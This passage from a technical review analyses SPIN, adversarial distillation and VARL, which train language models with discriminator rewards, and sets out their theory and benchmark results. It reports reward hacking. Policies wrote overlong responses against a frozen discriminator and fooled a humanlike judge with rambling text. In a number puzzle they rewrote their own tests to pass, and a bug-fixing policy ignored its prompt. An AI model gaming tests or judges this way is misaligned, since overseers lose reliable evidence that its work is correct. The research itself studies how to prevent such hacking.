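Chen and colleagues prove two results about when this process converges, assuming that the network can represent the data distribution exactly. If the old model already matches the data, no new model can achieve a lower loss, whatever the value of λ. This is because winner and loser then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to occur in either order, and any gap that lowers the loss in one order raises it by at least as much in the other. If the old model doesn't match the data, a new model can achieve a lower loss for some value of λ.

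A second theorem gives the exact result of a round with the logistic loss, provided that the network can represent it:

new ∝ old × (data/old)^(1/λ).

This equals the old model only if the old model already matches the data distribution, so an ideal learner stops changing only when it reaches that distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits the model's performance. As with a co-trained discriminator, training toward this target also makes a model help less often if it started out helping more often than the demonstrators.

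### The exact update on two features

In the earlier example, a formatting habit appeared in 2% of the model's answers and 98% of the demonstrators', while 60% of the model's answers and 80% of the demonstrators' were helpful. With λ = 2, the update makes each answer's new probability proportional to the square root of its old probability times its probability in the data. If the features are independent, each feature's new odds are the geometric mean of its odds in the model and in the data. The odds of the habit are 1/49 in the model and 49 in the data, so the new odds are 1, or 50%. The odds of a helpful answer are 1.5 and 4, so the new odds are 2.45, or 71%.

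| | Has the habit | Helpful | Reward for the habit | Reward for helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.60 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 7.78 | 0.98 |
| After round 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| After round 3 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 0.25 |
| Data | 0.98 | 0.80 | – | – |

The first round's rewards match an ideal discriminator's. Each round halves every remaining gap in log-odds, so the reward for the habit stays about eight times the reward for helping. SPIN has no mechanism for learning either one at the expense of the other.

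More generally, each round closes 1/λ of the gap. At λ = 1, an ideal learner matches the data in one round, and when λ is below 1/2, it overshoots by more each round. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the last. An exact update at 0.1 would raise helpfulness from 60% to more than 99.99% in the first round and drop it almost to zero in the second. This didn't happen because they made only two passes through the data per round at a low learning rate, which stopped the model far short of the minimum. The theorem therefore indicates where SPIN is heading but doesn't describe the actual rounds well.

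### What changes for a finite learner

At the start of a round, when the new and old models are identical, the average gradient of SPIN's loss is λ/2 times that of SFT on the same demonstrations. The model's own responses contribute nothing on average, because raising the probability of each response in proportion to how often the model already writes it leaves the model unchanged. SPIN's first step therefore uses the same information as SFT. The two methods diverge later in the round, as SPIN gives less weight to pairs of human and model responses that the new model already separates.

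As with the logistic regression described earlier, learning the habit first slows the learning of helpfulness. A learner that already recognises the habit must learn helpfulness mainly from pairs whose two responses match on the habit, and in the example these are only 4% of first-round pairs. If the habit reaches 50% by the next round, half of the new pairs match, so the learner has more pairs from which to learn helpfulness.

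The reward's log-ratio form can also make it fail on paraphrases. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. They trained both kinds on the same preference pairs, in which the winning responses agreed with a statement and the losing ones disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the ordinary reward models were still 100% accurate, but the log-ratio rewards were about 2% accurate.

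An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the log-ratio rewards ranked the paraphrases almost exactly backwards. Razin and colleagues trace this to competition between tokens. Raising the probability of "yes" at some point in a response lowers the probability of other words that would fit there, possibly including "certainly". Increasing the winning response's reward can therefore reduce the reward of a response that means the same thing.

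The experiment was an extreme case, with only four winning and four losing responses. In a more realistic test on chat data, with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, the log-ratio rewards again did worse than ordinary reward models on paraphrases and translations, but they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. So they can learn something that carries over to other topics, but they are more likely to fail the surface-edit test. SPIN's authorship labels encourage reliance on particular words even more than the preference labels Razin and colleagues used.

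### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B that had already trained on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 chat dialogues. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and ran four rounds. The scores below are percentages on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard for open models, where the last column of each row is the average:

| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
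|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.4 | 43.7 | 74.2 | 26.8 | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.8 | 44.4 | 75.8 | 25.9 | 81.7 | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 63.4 | 49.2 | 72.7 | 35.1 | 84.4 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 65.9 | 54.9 | 73.7 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 63.2 |

DPO on about 62,000 pairs labeled with GPT-4's preferences brought the same starting model to 61.3. SPIN passed that score in its second round without any preference labels. Its score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers to chat questions from 1 to 10, rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds. These were good results for a 7-billion-parameter model in early 2024, though current models score much higher.

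More than three quarters of the gain in the average score came from two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Winogrande, a test of common sense, fell slightly.

### Who wrote the winning responses

The SPIN paper describes its dataset as human-annotated and its method as distinguishing the model's responses from human ones. But it also notes, when describing the experiments, that OpenAI's Turbo APIs produced the dialogues. The dataset's documentation confirms this. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, made the original UltraChat by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one playing the user and the other the assistant. ChatGPT also generated topics, questions and writing tasks.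 Human writing entered mainly as web passages for the assistant to summarise, translate or rewrite.

SPIN's experiments therefore compared a small model's responses with ChatGPT's. Under its theorem, training can at most make the model match ChatGPT's distribution of responses. The prompts also came from a model imitating a user, so the data doesn't show how ChatGPT responds to what real users ask.

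Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, created the 200,000-dialogue subset after a model they fine-tuned on all of UltraChat ended up imitating its flaws. The model often used incorrect capitalisation and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation, which was wrong in about 5% of the data, and filtered out responses containing such phrases.

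Some instances of both problems survived the clean-up, and the model learned them through SPIN. One prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about lacking access to the latest data, spells "horsham" in lower case and refers the user to official statistics. The starting model had capitalised the name. After one round of SPIN, the model wrote "horsham" and opened with almost the same disclaimer, but went on to describe the town's economy anyway. After the third round, it still opened with a disclaimer, then gave growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8% that it attributed to a 2019 report.

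The lower-case letter is purely an authorship artifact. The disclaimer could reflect a value, since an honest assistant has a reason to admit what it doesn't know, but SPIN reproduced the admission without the restraint that should accompany it. In another of the paper's examples, the change was more substantial. The starting model gave exact percentages for how people in Southampton commute, and after two rounds the model described the options without figures, as the dataset's answer does. These are a few selected examples, and the model may have trained on the answers it came to resemble, so they show what SPIN can pick up but not how often it does.

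### Keeping the rounds stable

SPIN's published algorithm takes its losing responses only from the previous model. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) point out that SPIN's official code draws them equally from the last two models. Chen and colleagues also mention reusing the previous round's responses when they describe their experiments. To test whether this matters, Alami and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma on UltraChat200k, using their own variant of SPIN. After three rounds, the average on the same six benchmarks was 47.60 with losing responses from two models and 46.69 with responses from one, which was barely different from the one-model average after the first round.

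Alami and colleagues also add a KL penalty for leaving the base model. In SPIN's reward, this amounts to replacing the old model with a blend proportional to old^α × base^(1−α). They report results for α = 0.95, because at values below 0.8 the model stayed too close to the base model to improve much. In their charts of MT-Bench scores, the penalised version appears to do better than ordinary SPIN in the humanities and sciences. They also tried drawing losing responses from all earlier models, an idea from game theory called fictitious play. This helped with some kinds of question but slightly hurt reasoning in the penalised version.

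Alami and colleagues' penalty makes training steadier, but it doesn't make the reward more selective, so a developer worried about artifacts would need something else. With λ = 2 and α = 0.95, an ideal learner would end up about 91% of the way from the base model's log-odds to the data's for every feature. In the two-feature example, it would show the habit in 96% of answers and helpfulness in 78.5%.

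### Triplets, and a mismatch between reward and likelihood

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, repeated SPIN from the same kind of starting model with 50,000 examples and five rounds. They used a broader set of ten benchmarks, so the averages are not comparable with those above:

| Training | Examples from the dataset | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 38.56 |
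| SFT | 50,000 | 40.65 |
| SFT | 200,000 | 42.01 |
| SPIN, round 3 (its best) | 50,000 | 41.14 |
| SPIN, round 5 | 50,000 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, round 5 | 50,000 | 43.47 |

SPIN declined on only some measures after the third round. Its score for following instructions kept rising and reached 22.9, up from 2.8 at the start, while its MMLU score fell to 53.6, about three points below the starting model's.

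Near convergence, noise is a more likely source of trouble than the vanishing difference between winners and losers, which Wang and colleagues blame. The consistent part of the training signal shrinks towards zero, but each pair still pushes the model towards one particular response and away from another. Wang and colleagues' explanation holds when the two responses in a pair are identical, because the gap is then zero for any new model and the loss gives no guidance. But when only the distributions match, two samples usually differ, and Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that the old model has the lowest possible loss.

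T-SPIN, an alternative to SPIN, adds a third response to each pair, written by the model as it was before the first round. The loss trains the new model to rank the dataset's response above the current model's and, with a smaller weight, the current model's above the original's. The second comparison still provides a useful training signal after the signal from the first has faded. It also assumes that training has improved the model so far, since nobody checks whether the current model's response is better than the original's.

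T-SPIN also drops the old model from the reward and uses the new model's log-probability alone. SPIN's log ratio measures how much more probable a response has become, which can differ from how probable it is. A response that goes from 1% to 3% gets a higher reward than one that goes from 60% to 50%, though the model will write the second far more often. In SPIN's second round, Wang and colleagues found that nearly half the samples had a higher reward but a lower likelihood. A version of T-SPIN that kept the old model in the reward scored lower in every round.

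By dropping the old model, T-SPIN loses SPIN's theoretical guarantee that a model matching the data distribution will stay there. Without the third response, and with the reward scaled as in the experiments, the model that exactly minimizes T-SPIN's loss gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the data divided by its probability under the old model. Once the old model matches the data, that ratio is the same for every response, so the model that minimizes the loss would choose among all responses uniformly at random. Real training stops long before reaching that point, and T-SPIN's scores rose in every round.

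An implicit reward can recognise good responses that the policy doesn't produce. Razin and colleagues trained a log-ratio reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It scored a valid route higher than an invalid one in 99.3% of new cases, although the model that defined it never generated a valid route. SPIN keeps the policy and discards the reward after each round, so its benchmark scores could understate what the reward had learned.

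### What the benchmark gains say about values

The rise in GSM8K scores is the best evidence that SPIN passes on more than artifacts, because a model can't solve the problems by copying surface features such as lower-case spelling. The rise is weaker evidence for the reward, since training on the demonstrations without a reward might have produced the same gain. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SFT on all 200,000 examples raised the GSM8K score from 25.9 to 42.3, while SPIN's best score was 36.6. With equal data, SFT's average over the ten benchmarks was about the same as SPIN's after five rounds. Chen and colleagues had found that more SFT slightly lowered the GSM8K score, which is hard to reconcile with the later result. Until someone explains the difference, SPIN's advantage over SFT is in doubt.

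Even an undisputed gain would show competence rather than values. A model can get better at school mathematics by writing out its steps as ChatGPT does, whatever goals ChatGPT or its developers had. MT-Bench comes closer to measuring what people want from an assistant, but its judge, GPT-4, comes from the same company as the model that wrote the winning responses and may favour a similar style.

The needless disclaimers are a better test, because what the demonstrator typically wrote differs from what people would endorse. A reward that captured helpfulness would penalize a disclaimer in an answer about cleaning a car. SPIN's exact update would instead reproduce such disclaimers as often as they occurred in the data. Tunstall and colleagues removed these answers because they judged them unhelpful. SPIN's labels could not have supplied that judgement, since they mark every response in the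 dataset as a winner.

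## Optimising against a frozen or a continually retrained discriminator

SPIN refreshes its comparison text only between rounds. A developer with a separate discriminator can train it once and freeze it, update it at every step, or do something in between. This choice affects what happens when the policy starts to exploit an authorship artifact.

### Why a frozen discriminator fails

A frozen discriminator has learned from demonstrations and the policy's earlier responses. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards higher scores, and the policy soon writes text unlike either. A cue that separated the two sources in training may be uninformative about this new text.

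Suppose that demonstrations average 330 tokens and the policy's responses average 300. Both lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and the two sources differ in no other way. The ideal log-odds for a response of L tokens are then

0.003 × (L − 315).

For a response of 330 tokens, this is a negligible 0.05. For 1,300 tokens it is about 3, which means a 95% probability that the response is a demonstration. The demonstrators would almost never write 1,300 tokens, but the original policy would do so even more rarely, and the density ratio only compares the two. The reward therefore keeps rising with length even when the classifier is exactly right. A real classifier also makes mistakes, and its training data contains no responses this long to correct them.

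In theory, the KL penalty could stop the policy in the right place. If the reward is the ideal log-odds and the reference model is the original policy, the best policy is proportional to

original × (demonstrations/original)^(1/β),

which has the same form as SPIN's exact update. At β = 1, the policy matches the demonstrations and averages 330 tokens. At β = 0.001, it would average 30,300 tokens, so in practice only a cap on length would stop it.

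Retraining the discriminator corrects the reward sooner. Once the policy's responses average 500 tokens, the ideal log-odds fall by 0.017 with each extra token, and long responses lose reward.

### Generative adversarial distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) directly compared a frozen discriminator with a continually retrained one in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small student model to match GPT-5 Chat using only the larger model's text. They collected GPT-5 Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They first trained the student on these answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for one epoch (a full pass through the data), while the discriminator learned to tell the two models' text apart. In the adversarial stage, the student wrote eight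 responses to each prompt, and the discriminator both scored them and trained on them. The KL weight β was 0.001.

For the frozen version, they trained a discriminator for two epochs on the fine-tuned student's responses and then stopped updating it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas GPT-5 Chat's answers to the main test prompts averaged 329. The co-trained version showed no sign of reward hacking over what the team describes as thousands of steps. (Their standard schedule has about 2,400 steps, a third of them warm-up.)

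Co-training did not keep responses at the teacher's length, however. These are the main test results for the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters:

| Model | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student after SFT | 50.6 | 319 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 |

GPT-4o rated each response alongside a reference answer it had generated itself, and a score of 50 means the two were rated equally. GAD made the student's responses about a third longer than the teacher's, which may have raised their scores. Ye and colleagues also picked the best-scoring checkpoint from each run after excluding those without an acceptable response length, so the discriminator was not the only safeguard against long responses. Human annotators did prefer GAD's responses, which won more than half of the comparisons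 and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing.

The student trained only with SFT shared more short word sequences with GPT-5 Chat than the GAD student did, but it scored lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that SFT memorises local wording, while GAD better captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". Length may explain some of the difference in overlap, because extra words lower the overlap score, but the result still suggests that a discriminator reward can improve responses without making the student copy phrases. It doesn't show that the reward measures more than style, since the way a model organises its answers can also be an authorship artifact.

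Frozen comparison text can work well if the policy doesn't search for high scores. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired GPT-5 Chat's answers with responses the student wrote before any training on those answers. It then trained the student on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and benchmark, and trained ten times faster. DPO on fixed pairs never rewards the student for new text, so the student has much less opportunity to find a classifier's errors.

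### Echo-N1's humanlike reward

*Echo-N1* describes a companion chatbot built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and reports two instances of reward hacking. The chatbot's "humanlike" reward was 1 if a judge considered a reply more likely written by a human than by a machine, and 0 otherwise.

The first judges were general-purpose models instructed to look for signs such as coherent reasoning or template-like phrasing. On a test set of human and machine text, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right label only 42% to 51% of the time. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One rambling reply about "secular morality" trailed off into repetitions of the word "you". Gemini labelled it human with 95 out of 100 confidence and attributed the repetition and fragments to overflowing emotion.

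The team then trained its own judge on human-written and model-written replies, without the conversations around them. This judge correctly classified 90.8% of the test set and 90.6% of a collection of replies that had fooled the earlier judges. But it also failed as a reward, because the policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that didn't fit the logic of the conversation.

A third judge also read the preceding conversation. Some of its training examples were human dialogues in which a model had written the last reply. In others, the team had swapped the final user messages of two dialogues, so the replies no longer fitted. The judge therefore had to learn to tell whether a reply made sense in context, which matters to the reader and is also a clue to authorship.

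The third judge caught only 31.3% of the replies that had fooled the earlier judges, but it was the only one the team found usable for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on old hacks therefore did not reliably predict whether a policy would find new ones. The third judge also worked without co-training, so better information can sometimes make a fixed judge usable.

There is little independent evidence that the reward made the chatbot more humanlike, though. SFT raised its score on the human-likeness part of a public benchmark from 2.85 to 3.08, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 3.12. The reinforcement learning also used a separate reward for empathy.

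### The life cycle of an artifact under co-training

Under co-training, the reward for an artifact shrinks as the policy copies it and vanishes once human and model text show it equally often, as with the quotation marks in the earlier example. If the policy produces the artifact more often than human writers do, the reward becomes a penalty. After the artifact stops affecting the reward, the discriminator can reduce its remaining errors only by learning other differences.

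This can expose deeper differences, but only if the policy can copy the artifact and some deeper difference remains. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite order in simulated robot arms that learned from human demonstrations. Early in training, the discriminator could use either progress on the task or irrelevant visual details. As a robot got better at the task, its progress looked more like the human's, so the discriminator had to rely more on the irrelevant details. The reward became less informative and the robot's performance fell.

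The problem is worse if the policy can't control the cue. In one experiment, the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations than in the policy's own attempts. A standard adversarial method with some added safeguards became worse at lifting a block, since no movement of the arm could change the gripper's colour. The method proposed in the same paper, which trains the discriminator not to rely on cues visible before the task has begun, still learned to lift the block.

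A language model chooses every token it writes, so it can copy most formatting habits. It cannot remove other differences from human text, such as rare words that its sampling settings exclude or facts that only the demonstrators know. Even if such a difference doesn't affect which response to a prompt scores highest, a discriminator that relies on it can make too few errors to learn much else.

A further difficulty arises when the policy succeeds, because the discriminator must label even an excellent response as the policy's. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) found in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* that training a discriminator to give successful attempts low scores significantly hindered learning. The same problem can arise when a policy already answers as well as the demonstrators, since the only remaining differences between their responses may be unrelated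 to quality.

Retraining the discriminator can also lead to cycles. According to *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018), a discriminator that trains only on the latest output can forget how to recognise earlier output, which lets the generator return to it. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) add in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* that this forgetting can keep training from converging. A chatbot might drop its bold headings when they start to lower its reward, hedge excessively instead, and return to headings once the discriminator has forgotten them. Each switch would raise the reward for a while without improving the answers.

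A discriminator that is too far ahead of the policy is also unhelpful. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports smaller gains from GAD than from other methods that train on the student's own responses. It suggests that when the student starts far from the teacher, the discriminator tells their responses apart so easily that its scores barely distinguish one student response from another. In Ye and colleagues' tests, omitting the student's warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, and omitting the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below SFT alone. Using a larger discriminator didn't help.

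*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to update the discriminator only when the policy's recent average reward from it is above a threshold.

### Keeping old failures in the training data

To keep the discriminator from forgetting the student's earlier failures, Ma and colleagues modified GAD so that half of each discriminator batch comes from a store of 4,096 recent comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, the teacher's answer and a response from an earlier version of the student. The student still learns only from its new responses. In their example, a student's typical failure shifts from made-up answers to unhelpful refusals. An ordinary discriminator would then train on few made-up answers, even though the student might well produce them again. The store keeps some of them in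 the training data.

Three judge models scored answers from two trained students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four sets of prompts. Averaged over the four sets, training with persistent negatives beat ordinary GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and judge. All 24 comparisons favoured the new method, but they shared prompts and reference answers, so they are not independent. Ordinary GAD sometimes barely improved on SFT. For one combination of student and judge, the averages were 42.5 for SFT, 42.6 for GAD and 43.9 with persistent negatives.

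In one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues also measured the discriminator's accuracy before each of 748 updates, defined as how often it scored the teacher's answer above a new student response. Accuracy fell below 50% six times with ordinary GAD and once with persistent negatives. During such a dip, the reward tends to favour the student's responses over the teacher's. Accuracy also varied less over the run with persistent negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.068 compared with 0.087 for ordinary GAD.

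The store holds only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, so the discriminator no longer trains on examples of habits the student dropped hundreds of steps earlier. The discriminator's average accuracy was about 90% in both runs. Some of that accuracy may come from having seen the same teacher answers before, but the students were probably still easy to tell from GPT-5 Chat. Training was steadier, but it had not reached the theoretical endpoint where the two sources are identical.

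### When rewards within a group are nearly equal

The discriminator learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, but the student learns from comparisons among its own responses. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that these two goals conflict. For a given average student score, GAD's discriminator loss is lowest when all of the student's responses to a prompt get the same score. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2, two student responses scoring 0 give an average loss of 0.13, while scores of −1 and 1 give 0.18.

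Near-ties matter because, for each prompt, GAD subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 3.00 and 3.01 become −1 and 1, as rewards of 1 and 5 would. A tiny difference, which could be random noise or a trivial habit, then influences the student as much as a large one.

Over a 1,500-step GAD run, about 8.5% of groups were near-ties, with a standard deviation below 15% of the overall standard deviation at that step. This share barely changed from the start to the end of training. When Cui and colleagues added 10% noise, the top-ranked response kept its place in only 79.5% of groups. They also doubled the number of responses per prompt with another student model, which made near-ties only slightly less common.

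The solution adds a term to the discriminator's loss that spreads each group's scores into roughly a bell curve, then stretches the larger gaps before the student learns from them. With both changes, the top response stayed top-ranked in 91.3% of groups under the same noise, and a 3-billion-parameter student's score on the main benchmark rose from 48.4 to 50.2.

The higher score suggests that the clearer rankings contained some useful information about quality. But the method spreads the scores whether or not the responses differ in quality. In the run that Cui and colleagues analysed, only groups of eight identical responses had a small spread. If eight responses differed only in punctuation, the method could still produce a confident ranking, and the student would learn from it.

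### What a stable run can establish

A stable run is evidence that the policy has not found an artifact it can exploit without the discriminator catching up, but not that the reward contains the demonstrators' values, because rewards from two stable runs can disagree. Ma and colleagues used the final discriminators from ordinary GAD and from their own method to score the same eight responses to each of 128 new prompts. The two discriminators' rankings of each prompt's responses had an average correlation of 0.80. Both had learned from the same teacher's answers, so their differences can't all reflect what the teacher was trying to achieve.

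Training can also stabilise while the policy keeps a flaw it shares with the demonstrators. Once the policy writes needless disclaimers as often as the demonstrators do, the disclaimers no longer affect the reward, so the policy can keep writing them.

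## Limiting what the discriminator can see

A developer can hide an artifact from the discriminator instead of waiting for co-training to gradually eliminate it. Damani and colleagues do this in VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which combines a co-trained discriminator with a verifier.

VARL passes every response through a function called a feature map before the discriminator reads it. In bug fixing, the map deletes the model's reasoning and keeps the repaired program. Human fixes come without written reasoning, so its presence would show that the model wrote the response. For stories, the map removes much more. The discriminator reads only a description of each story, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, writes at most three sentences under each of five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality).

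If z is the output of the map, the ideal discriminator becomes

D* = h(z|x) / (h(z|x) + p(z|x)),

where h(z|x) is the total probability of all the human responses that the map turns into z, and p(z|x) is the same total for the policy. Two responses with the same z always get the same reward. In the earlier example, a map that made all quotation marks straight would cut the reward for that habit from 7.78 to zero and leave the reward for helping at 0.98.

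The policy also gets no reward for matching anything else the map discards. If the descriptions never mention sentence rhythm, the policy can't learn it from the discriminator. But summaries still carry some information about length, because the story prompt includes a question about whether the writing is concise or repetitive.

### Multiplying by the verifier's result

VARL's reward is V × D, where V is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The obvious alternative is V + D. The difference matters most when the policy can trick the verifier, as these invented scores show:

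| Answer | V | D | V + D | V × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tricks the verifier | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Whether the scores are added or multiplied, an honest correct answer beats a trick by 0.45. But early in training most honest attempts fail, so tricks compete mainly with honest failures. Adding the scores gives the trick an advantage of 0.55 over an honest failure, while multiplying them gives it an advantage of 0.05. When Damani and colleagues tried both, the choice made little difference in bug fixing, but multiplication worked substantially better on a puzzle that allowed cheating.

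Multiplication also limits which discriminator score a developer can use. The ideal log-odds reward averages −KL, which is negative until the policy matches the demonstrations. A failed answer earns zero, so a policy trained on this reward could score higher by failing. D avoids this problem because it is always between 0 and 1.

Damani and colleagues say that multiplication makes correctness the primary objective. This is true of single responses, since any pass earns more than any failure. But a policy's average reward is its pass rate times the average D of its passing responses, so a higher D can make up for a lower pass rate. A policy that passes 60% of the time with an average D of 0.5 earns 0.30, while one that passes 80% of the time with an average D of 0.3 earns 0.24.

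Because D affects the reward only when a response passes, the discriminator trains only on the policy's passing responses, so it can focus on how correct answers differ from the demonstrations. Half of these responses come from a store of recent ones and half from a random sample of all passing responses since training began, so the discriminator trains on old failures for much longer than in Ma and colleagues' method. Damani and colleagues skip its updates whenever it classifies at least 80% of the newest batch correctly.

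### Raw stories against summaries

To test the feature map directly, Damani and colleagues trained two story-writing policies, one against a discriminator that read full stories and the other against a discriminator that read the descriptions. The discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on length, an easy cue, at the expense of more useful ones, as with line breaks in AI-text detection. The policy trained against it wrote stories that swung between longer and shorter during training. With descriptions, training was steadier and the verifier's reward was higher.

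The higher reward may have a second cause. The verifier for stories was a judge model that compared the policy's story with a human one. During training this judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the descriptions contained the judge's assessments of structure, coherence and originality. These could have helped the discriminator steer the policy towards stories the judge would rate highly. Trimming all the raw stories to the same length would have shown how much of the improvement came from hiding length.

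### Results on three tasks

| Task | Demonstrations | Verifier | Before | After VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 22,000 human fixes | Unit tests | 50% fixed | 65% fixed |
| Stories | 25,000 popular stories from Reddit | Judge model prefers the story to a human one | 2% preferred | 22% preferred |
| Number puzzle | o4-mini's answers to 15,000 puzzles | Tests that the policy can edit | 20% solved | 60% solved |

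In bug fixing, training on the verifier alone reached about the same accuracy as VARL, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch even though its prompt told it not to. VARL's edits were close in size to human ones. One buggy program used the wrong symbol for powers and lost its list of numbers by misusing Python's sort command. The model with only supervised fine-tuning fixed only the first error. The verifier-only model replaced the program with a different incorrect one. VARL fixed both errors and left the rest of the program unchanged.

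Training on the discriminator alone taught the model to make small edits but not to fix more bugs. Damani and colleagues infer that style is easier to imitate than correctness, because the size of an edit is visible in a demonstration while its correctness is only implicit. The failure may be due as much to the discriminator as to the demonstrations. The discriminator started as a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model that could fix only half the bugs, so it may have been poor at recognising a working fix. Damani and colleagues also cite RARO, a method that trained a critic adversarially and did well on reasoning tasks without a verifier.

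For the final evaluation, GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, with a different prompt. It still picked the human story about 78% of the time. Verifier-only training won slightly more often than VARL, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Also, 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. Training with the discriminator alone barely improved the win rate. Most of the gain in judged quality therefore came from the judge's preferences, while the discriminator kept the stories varied and closer to human ones.

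### A puzzle that allows cheating

In the number puzzle, the policy has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 with 54/2 + 29. The policy returns one file with its solution and another with the tests, so it can also pass by rewriting the tests. Damani and colleagues measured this reward hacking as the gap between the pass rate on the returned tests and the pass rate on the originals.

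Verifier-only training produced hacking rates above 96% at all three KL penalties tested (β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01). VARL's hacking rate was 1%, and its true accuracy was close to that of a policy trained on tests it couldn't alter.

They say the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, and a hacked answer can reuse much of the ordinary wording. But the penalties were also tiny. A policy that always hacks incurs a penalty of at least β log(1/q), where q is how often the reference model hacks. If q is 1% and β is 0.01, that minimum is about 0.05, while the reward for passing is 1. The comparison doesn't rule out that a stronger penalty would have worked better, although it might also have made honest answers harder to learn.

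OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations for this task, and 10% of them hacked the tests. VARL's policy thus cheated less than its demonstrator. The reward seems to favour what a demonstrator ought to write over what it typically writes, which would be evidence that it encodes values.

An ideal discriminator would instead encourage more hacking if hacks made up 10% of the demonstrations. Hacks were roughly 2% of the policy's passing answers at the end of training, so the ideal D for a hack would be 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 0.83. Two features of the training could explain why hacking stayed rare. First, the policy had briefly hacked more often around step 30, and the store of old responses may have kept those hacks in the discriminator's training data. Second, the policy later hacked so rarely that reinforcement learning had few hacks to reward. Neither explanation requires the discriminator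 to have learned that cheating is wrong. If o4-mini had cheated in most of its demonstrations, the same method would probably have taught cheating. Damani and colleagues expect protection against hacking only when the demonstrations contain desirable behaviour.

### When style is what people want

Programmers care about edit size, even though it may sound like a matter of style. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest repair for each. GPT-5.4 fixed one single-line bug by deleting five lines and adding 60. Three experienced developers then compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing the source of each repair. In 94.8% of the pairs where a majority picked one repair as easier to review, they picked the one with the smaller edit.

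According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of real projects also want much more than code that passes tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written code changes. After adjusting for inconsistency between reviews, it estimated that they would reject about half of the changes that passed automated tests. Some had poor code quality, while others broke existing code or did not fix the problem. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, although the projects had adopted all of them. Demonstrations from such projects reflect varying standards, so a discriminator would learn a mixture of them.

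VARL's small edits look more like a sign of quality than an authorship artifact. Many programmers would object to reviewing 60 unnecessary lines, but few would care if a temporary variable had a different name.

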